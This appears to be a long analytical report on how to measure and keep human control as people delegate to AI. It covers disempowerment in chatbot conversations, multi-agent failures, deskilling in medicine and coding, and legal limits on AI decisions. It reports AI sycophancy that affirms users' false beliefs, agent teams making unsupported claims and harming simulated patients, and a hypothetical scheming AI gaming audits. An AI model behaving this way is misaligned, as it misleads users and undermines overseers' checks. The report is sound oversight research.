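Users were already giving the agent more freedom before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step.

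That is plausible, but an interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how many harmful actions went ahead. People also interrupt for other reasons. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Averages can hide the most ambitious uses. Claude Code's median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 0.8% figure is only limited reassurance, because the imaginary hospital group became dependent through the combined effect of early steps, each of which it could have reversed.

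### What people hand over in conversation

Researchers can't plant errors in people's real conversations about personal matters such as divorce, so they have looked for signs of lost control in what people write. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude assistant from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

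For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could leave them believing that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really hold that view, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, since a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want using satellite navigation.

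A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of handing over value judgements or actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

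Some people showed signs of actual harm. They sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs of actions like these that didn't fit the person's values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of people adopting distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

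An AI model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a scale with only four levels, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates are therefore more useful as rough estimates than as a precise baseline.

Claude most often contributed to distorted beliefs by emphatically agreeing with what someone already believed, including claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Invented facts played little part. In many of these conversations, the person asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. A deception detector might catch some of this if the model internally represented the belief as false, but Sharma and colleagues didn't examine its internal activity.

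Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over time, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer users would have complained about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

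Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were above average even where people had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values. This fits Oberman's assumption that people rate an adviser more highly as they come to rely on it more. It doesn't test that assumption, because nobody compared how heavy and light users rated the same answer.

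Developers often use ratings to train a preference model, which predicts what answers people will like and helps reward the assistant for giving them. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, selecting the answers that Anthropic's preference model scored highest did little to change the share that were disempowering. Training the assistant with that model would therefore not have made the problem much worse, but wouldn't have fixed it.

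### What companies count

Companies have mostly measured other things. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, employees did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising the AI. The researchers saw no significant layoffs and no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required.

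At first, companies often judged the tools by how many employees used them. Later, as finance departments asked for a return on the investment, companies looked more at hours saved, quality and new capabilities. None of the companies had a method for valuing the general-purpose tools that employees used as they liked. User counts measure demand and hours saved measure speed, but neither measures whether the new supervisors notice mistakes.

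Armstrong and Shah think a worker who uses AI as a shortcut is unlikely to have errors traced back to them. One remedy they suggest is random additional checks, like those that keep airport security screeners attentive. A company could add planted errors to those checks at little extra cost. But it would have trouble setting a baseline if every team had already adopted AI.

The study relied heavily on interviews at large, established companies during their first three years with the technology. It is good evidence of what such companies chose to measure, but it can't show whether control was weakening at companies that didn't check for this.

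### Testing an assistant before people use it

Developers can look for risks before users lose control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. It tests six behaviours meant to support that capacity: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries.

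AI models wrote the 3,000 test messages and scored the answers out of ten, deducting points for particular faults. In one test, a student wants help understanding a result in statistics but asks not to have it explained directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, which earned ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and got zero. In tests for value manipulation, users state an odd preference, such as one for palindromes, that would mean giving up money or some other conventional benefit. An assistant loses points if it steers them back towards the conventional choice.

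Support for agency was low to moderate across the 25 models. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single combined score would hide a serious weakness. The models are now old, and their scores matter less than the method.

The benchmark measures what an assistant writes, not how it affects the reader. Finding out whether guiding questions leave students more capable a year later would require a trial with students. Support for agency can also conflict with a user's wishes, since an experienced user may want a quick answer rather than a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore warn developers against trying to maximise the score.

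### Harm from groups of well-behaved agents

Tests of one assistant can miss harm that appears only when several work together. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

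The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse. A safety test of a single agent would not have predicted either gap.

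None of the agents had a conflicting goal or an instruction to deceive. The team's agents tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was harming patients, or to fix it when they did notice. On the sepsis task, the gap between the team and the single agent averaged 24 points over five models, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. They explained the gap in news recommendations less well.

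Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. All the models tested were Claude models, so other companies' models may need different remedies.

Agents that each serve a different person can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator serving everyone, using 77 scenarios and models from several companies. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%. In the larger teams, many agents never acted,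 and no agent set priorities for the group.

These teams did produce falsehoods. When the agents acted as personal assistants arranging a shared meal or trip, they made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs with Claude Opus 5 teams and 53% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 teams. An AI judge identified the claims, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human judgments. They also didn't show that the false claims caused the worse results.

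Unread messages are a better-supported explanation. In nearly every completed run, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's special request, but it had the message in view in only about half to two thirds of cases. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Counting honoured requests revealed the failure whatever its cause, while a deception detector could have flagged the false claims and still missed the unread messages.

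A good result for the group can still be bad for the people who delegate to AI agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents chose between routes. Mixed groups had lower total costs than agent-only groups. But where agents were numerous, they had higher costs than the human participants, and those costs might fall on the people who sent them. An assessor should therefore report results separately for people who delegate and people who don't.

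### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements for a whole society. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), they would track AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, the amount of cultural content it produces and the extent of its use in policymaking and legal processes. They don't say what level of any indicator should trigger a response, so their proposal lacks the fourth step.

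The US government already records a related figure, the share of gross domestic income (the total income earned from production in the country) that goes to employees as pay and benefits.

If AI replaced workers on a large scale, the share of total income that goes to employees would probably fall. But this share had drifted down for decades before generative AI existed, and it can also fall when profits grow because companies face less competition or move work abroad. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less pay. If pay fell from 52% to 50% of total income while that income grew by 5%, employees as a group would earn about 1% more than before. Most of the rest also goes to people, as Davidson argued about the owners of capital.

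Above all, the figure measures income, not who makes decisions. Caseworkers who approve whatever an AI recommends still draw their salaries, so employees could lose control while their share of income stayed the same. The figure would be more informative alongside other measures. The case that workers were losing influence would be much stronger if their share of income fell fastest in the industries that delegated most to AI, and strikes there stopped having any effect.

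### Warnings that come too late

An indicator helps only if it changes early enough for people to respond. If *L* is the delay before it changes, *R* the time needed to respond, and *T* the time until the decision becomes too hard to reverse, a useful warning requires *L* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose the benefits office has 50 caseworkers who can decide a claim without AI and needs 30 of them to take all the work back. If it loses four every three months and trains no replacements, it will be down to 30 after 15 months. Retraining takes six months, so a warning has to come within the first nine. Courts that rule on appeals 18 months after a decision would reveal the AI's mistakes far too late. The office could detect weak checking within a month by planting errors. It could also count the caseworkers who can still decide claims without AI and start training when the number fell below 45, which would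 happen by the sixth month.

Indicators of lost capacity can therefore give earlier warning than indicators of harm. The objection is stronger for a whole society, where nobody knows *T* and a response might take years of legislation. By the time a fall in pay's share of national income was unmistakable, workers might already have lost much of the bargaining power they would need to reverse it.

### Gaming the numbers and finding the cause

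Managers can improve an indicator without improving control. The benefits office could plant obvious errors or tell caseworkers which week the test will take place, so an outside auditor should choose both the errors and the dates. The AI would have little chance to cheat if the auditor inserted the planted recommendations after the AI had finished its work. But if the AI also summarised the files for the caseworkers, it could influence the test, and the result would depend partly on its honesty.

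A change in an indicator also doesn't show what caused it. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why disempowerment potential had risen, because the models, the users and the people giving ratings may all have changed at the same time. Srinivasan and colleagues could say much more about AI teams because they changed how the teams were organised while keeping the model and task the same. An office could similarly give the AI to half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare their catch rates with the other half's.

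Some responses to a failure don't require knowing its cause. Caseworkers who miss 60 out of 100 errors need more practice or fewer files, whether the AI has become more persuasive or they are tired. Changing the AI does require knowing the cause, because retraining that corrects a misunderstood target might not fix a system that is hiding a plan.

Measures of harm would give no warning of a scheming AI, because it would behave well until nobody could stop it. But a schemer that relied on people to hand it decisions would also need more authority and less effective checking. Tests of who can still make decisions could detect both changes, even if they didn't reveal its plan. If it broke into computer systems instead, those tests might show nothing until it had succeeded, and a deception detector would have a better chance of catching it.

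## Studies of human skill and judgement under AI assistance

A caseworker who misses 60 of 100 planted errors may have lost the ability to spot them or never acquired it. Or the caseworker may be able to spot errors but have stopped looking because the AI is usually right. The office needs to know which explanation is right, because refresher training does little for someone who isn't looking.

Deskilling affects people who could once do the work. People who train with AI from the start may never learn the work, so they have no earlier skill to refresh. Over-trust can affect anyone, including experts, and in principle it ends when somebody switches the AI off. Researchers can partly separate these effects by taking the AI away and comparing people with their own earlier results or with colleagues who trained without it.

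### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish clinics where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

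The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people. On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before they had it. Comparing only the days with and without AI after its introduction would make the AI appear to raise detection by about three percentage points.

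The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which a heavier workload would probably change. Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they were initially highest, as would happen if those initial rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

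Even if AI was responsible, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without the AI. They point to an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using a similar AI. If doctors keep that habit when the AI is off, the problem is closer to over-trust than to lost knowledge, and it might pass.

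A newer trial gives some support to this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after using AI differed reliably from its rate before.

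The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers.) But their trial could have missed a large loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced group had about 17 months more practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some deskilling. Three of its seven members also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

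A temporary loss is far less serious than a permanent one for an institution that wants to take a decision back from AI, provided it can cope until the loss fades. Neither study measured how long that takes.

### Learning a job that the AI already does

People who are still learning a skill have more to lose from AI assistance. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 50% compared with 65%, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

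The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Programmers without the assistant had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them something. Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used it:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
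|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

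These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own approach. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more with any tool, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, because people using them don't have to think of questions to ask.

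*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in schools. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at one Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test. Another group had a version with guardrails, which gave hints without revealing the answer. They solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better on the test than pupils who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

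The guardrails apparently prevented the harm, but the very large improvement in practice produced no extra learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were doing well. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned. The experiment covered a few weeks of material at one school and used AI that is now three years old.

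The results of later studies are more mixed. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed 52 studies that could test cause and effect, 42 of them about AI tools for students. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates learned an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI. Those with AI knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Their advantage lasted better if they had mainly asked for explanations rather than drafts.

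Some results conflict with the Turkish findings about guardrails. In another experiment, students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Withholding answers is therefore not a reliable way to protect learning. Most of the studies in the review took place in universities, and none followed students long enough to show whether the gains or losses last.

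Nobody has good data on whether a whole profession is ceasing to train competent newcomers. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), this is because records of how people use AI at work mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments that measure learning are too small to cover a profession. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

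### Over-trust in the people who supervise

Aviation faced these problems long before generative AI. An autopilot does most of the routine flying, so pilots get less practice at flying by hand, yet they may have to do it when something goes wrong. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of result an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Fortune (2025), reporting on the Polish colonoscopy study, noted earlier evidence that aviation professionals had relied on automation too much, at the expense of safety. That evidence supports a concern about over-trust but doesn't show how quickly manual flying skill fades. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, and few offices that use AI have anything comparable.

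*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor has to approve steps, follow a long plan and foresee side effects while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as when experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper argues that the less often supervisors examine the work closely, the worse they get at it.

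Poor human judgement could also damage the AI's training. If tired supervisors approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training that rewards approval will favour confident, skimmable reports, which make supervisors even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but don't show it happening in a product. It could happen without the AI having a hidden plan, but it would also help an AI that had one, because such an AI could learn which failures people rarely inspect. People who consider deception the top safety priority therefore also have a reason to want competent human supervisors, if only to keep the training data reliable.

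But people can also trust AI too little. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes doctors who become reluctant to act on an AI's advice after seeing it make mistakes or raise too many alarms. A hospital that aimed only to make its staff more sceptical could lose the benefit it bought the AI for.

### A case where relying on AI found more cancers

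That benefit can be large. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported arm, an AI marked suspicious areas and scored each scan from 1 to 10. Only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and one radiologist read the rest, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes.

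According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, although chance could explain this. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The trial didn't test whether radiologists who work with AI can still read scans as well without it, so it doesn't contradict the Polish study. It does show how much deskilling patients might reasonably accept. If relying on AI cut the radiologists' unaided detection rate by six percentage points, from 73.8% to 67.8%, the programme would still find more cancers than it would without AI, unless the AI was unavailable more than half the time. The risk of an occasional breakdown is therefore a poor reason to refuse an AI this good.

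Staffing is a bigger obstacle to going back. If the health service cut its radiologists' reading hours by 44% to match the lighter workload, returning to double reading would take almost 80% more hours than it had left. Radiologists take years to train, so the service could lose the ability to work without the AI even if the remaining radiologists lost no skill.

### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

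Mitchell and colleagues propose some two dozen ways to keep supervisors competent, including enforced breaks, rewards for careful review, and a rule that nobody should approve AI output they benefit from. Some of the proposals draw on older research into automation and some are new. The paper calls on others to evaluate them. The evidence on four of the most practical ones is uneven.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent deskilling. Doctors in the Polish clinics did nearly half of their examinations unaided after the AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, a nurse who triages without the ranked list one day a month may not get much protection. Unaided work may give too little feedback, since nobody tells a doctor about an adenoma that nobody saw. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide that feedback, though none of these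 studies tested it. An employer would also have to make sure the practice was really unaided. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and in another pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should reduce over-trust, because a person who has already committed to an answer will notice when the AI disagrees. Walker and colleagues describe a small experiment in which students who had to answer first rated the AI as less credible than did students who could use it freely. However, research on American college students found no significant learning benefit from making them attempt a task before they could use AI. Judging first may therefore help competent people stay alert but do little to build learners' skills. People may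 also dislike it, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

Planted errors have proved useful for measuring whether people are paying attention, as in the test with Claude Code users. That test didn't address whether planted errors also make people pay more attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers this closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

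Rotation can mean moving people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The Polish clinics had in effect rotated their doctors between assisted and unassisted days, so their results count somewhat against rotation of the second kind. Moving people between different tasks may well relieve boredom, but the trials described here don't test this, and staff who move too often may never become expert at anything.

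Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions. Doctors, for example, could spend three months recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's and three months working as usual, in random order. Researchers would then test them on recorded examinations with the AI off. The same design would work for nurses or caseworkers.

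### Which skills are worth keeping

Nobody could keep every skill that AI makes unnecessary, and trying would have little point. A common hope is that people can become good judges of the work instead of doing it. This works best when anyone can see whether the result is good, as when a taxi passenger who can't drive checks that they have reached the right address. But a doctor who wants to know whether an AI has missed an adenoma has to search the bowel for adenomas, so judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. Similarly, a triage nurse in the imaginary hospital can't tell that the ranked list has put a patient too low without assessing the patient.

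People also seem to learn to judge work by doing it themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who became better at finding errors were those who wrote their own code. The two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it closely scored highest of all, so people may also be able to learn this way, but two people are far too few to rely on.

Evidence from working programmers is also mixed. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, found signs that reading code, like writing it, is becoming less relevant as engineers put more trust in what the AI produces. A common prediction had been that they would write less code and spend more time reading the AI's. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that developers could understand code they hadn't written if it followed conventions they shared, and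 that working well with AI was a separate skill, which seniority didn't reliably predict. Employers could therefore teach it. Somebody still has to read code that departs from the conventions, and the paper recommends that tools point out those parts.

Researchers who favour automated detection may reply that an AI monitor doesn't get tired, and that the automated check in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than people did. For tasks like that, paying to maintain human reviewers' skills may be a waste. But somebody still has to define what the monitor should treat as a problem. At the hospital, that took a doctor who knew what good care for long-stay patients looked like.

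Being able to criticise an AI's work is also different from being able to take it over. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) directly tests the second ability. After novice programmers had built a working enrolment system, the researchers switched off their AI, planted a fault in the code and gave them 30 minutes to repair it. A hospital could run a similar test by giving staff a simulated waiting room without the AI's ranked list.

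The skills most worth paying to maintain are those that would take longest to rebuild and that people need in order to see what the AI has left out. Triage meets both criteria. Writing rosters probably doesn't, as long as the group can hire experienced clerks, though it would still want a few people who know how its own wards work. Only enough nurses need to stay in practice at unaided triage to keep the hospital's emergency department open while they retrain the others.

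If the Swedish programme went back to double reading without AI on one working day in 20 to give radiologists practice, it would miss about three more of every 1,000 cancers. Radiologists could get the same practice on recorded scans without missing those cancers, but it would take up their time.

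## Laws and company rules that limit what AI may decide

Nurses who keep up their triage skills can protect patients only if the hospital still lets them make some triage decisions. A limit on what AI may decide reserves those decisions for them in advance, whatever the system's motives are. If the imaginary hospital group had never let its scheduling system triage patients, the flaw in the system's target would have affected beds and rosters but not the emergency queue, even if nobody had discovered the flaw.

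Governments and companies can ban AI from making certain decisions, require a person's approval, cap the money or scope involved, make the AI's authority expire, or guarantee that somebody can stop the system. These limits vary widely in how well they protect against an AI that hides nothing.

### How each kind of limit works

A ban keeps a decision away from AI. Whoever writes it has to know beforehand which decisions matter, and an AI can still influence a banned decision through the ones it is allowed to make. A hospital AI that may not triage patients but writes the staff rosters still determines how many nurses are available for triage. According to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the European Union's AI Act has banned some practices since February 2025. For example, companies may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from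 a profile of their personality, or to distort people's behaviour through deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. Neither of these bans covers an AI that gains authority by being useful.

Under prior approval, a person must approve what the AI proposes before it takes effect. This stops an AI that acts openly only if the person would object to the proposal. The hospital system's rankings looked sensible one patient at a time, so a nurse who conscientiously checked every one would probably not have prevented the harm.

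Caps limit how much an AI can do before a person has to agree. Suppose the hospital lets its system place any order below £10,000. At 300 orders a day, the system could still commit almost £3 million daily without a signature. It wouldn't have to deceive anyone by splitting large orders, because efficient purchasing systems tend to place small, frequent orders anyway. The hospital would also need a cap on the daily total that, as in Oberman's model, the AI couldn't change.

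With an expiry date, an AI system's authority ends unless someone renews it. The hospital board never had to vote to keep its system, so the system stayed. If the authority to triage lapsed every six months, the board would have to justify renewing it regularly, while it could still manage without the system. Renewals need to come often enough. The invented benefits office had nine months to begin retraining its caseworkers, so a yearly renewal would come three months too late. Renewal also becomes a formality once no staff are left who could do the work instead.

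The limit people most often ask for is a power to stop the system. It would have helped the hospital least, because the board already had that power and didn't dare to use it. A stop button is much more useful when a system malfunctions suddenly or turns out to be scheming, because then the people in charge want to press it.

### European law on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act combines several of these limits. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act classes systems that triage emergency patients and systems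 that assess claims for public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 would cover the hospital and the benefits office.

The article addresses over-trust better than most rules do, by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But an overseer can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. The article also requires that people be able to reject a recommendation, but it sets no test of whether they reject the right ones. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which may not include a hospital's slow loss of the ability to run itself. The wording about a safe state is the most promising, since a regulator could read it as requiring a hospital to show that its wards would keep running after a halt.

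For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors, as the benefits caseworkers did, and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 64%, because both would miss only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). If both tend to trust the AI on the same cases, the second reviewer catches few additional errors.

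None of this applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU moved the start date for the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including those for triage and benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, start in August 2028, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

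*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

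Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR forbids automated decisions about individuals or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, observed that the answer has far-reaching consequences for companies and the people they judge. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle. It also held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This makes it harder for a company to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve".

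The UK has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions, as *Automated individual decision-making* notes. In the UK version of the regulation, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which is a better test than whether a person took part at all. But companies may now make many more solely automated decisions, provided they inform people and let them contest the result. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive information such as health records, so they would still cover the hospital's triage. A minister can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to a vote in Parliament.

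All these rights belong to individuals, who can use them only if they know that something went wrong. A chronically ill patient sent home early sees one decision and has no reason to suspect a pattern. Article 22 could help that patient contest a ranking, but the hospital could answer every complaint properly and still become unable to work without its AI system.

### Soldiers and superpowers

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed on human control of military AI. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters (2026) quoted him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.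 The narrower version would let an AI choose targets within an operation that a general had approved.

In China's account, which Thorbecke (2026) discusses in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is broader than Bessent's version but no more specific. Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in neither government's written statements, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 40 targets.

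### The White House accord

The United States has relied on promises from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later legislation.

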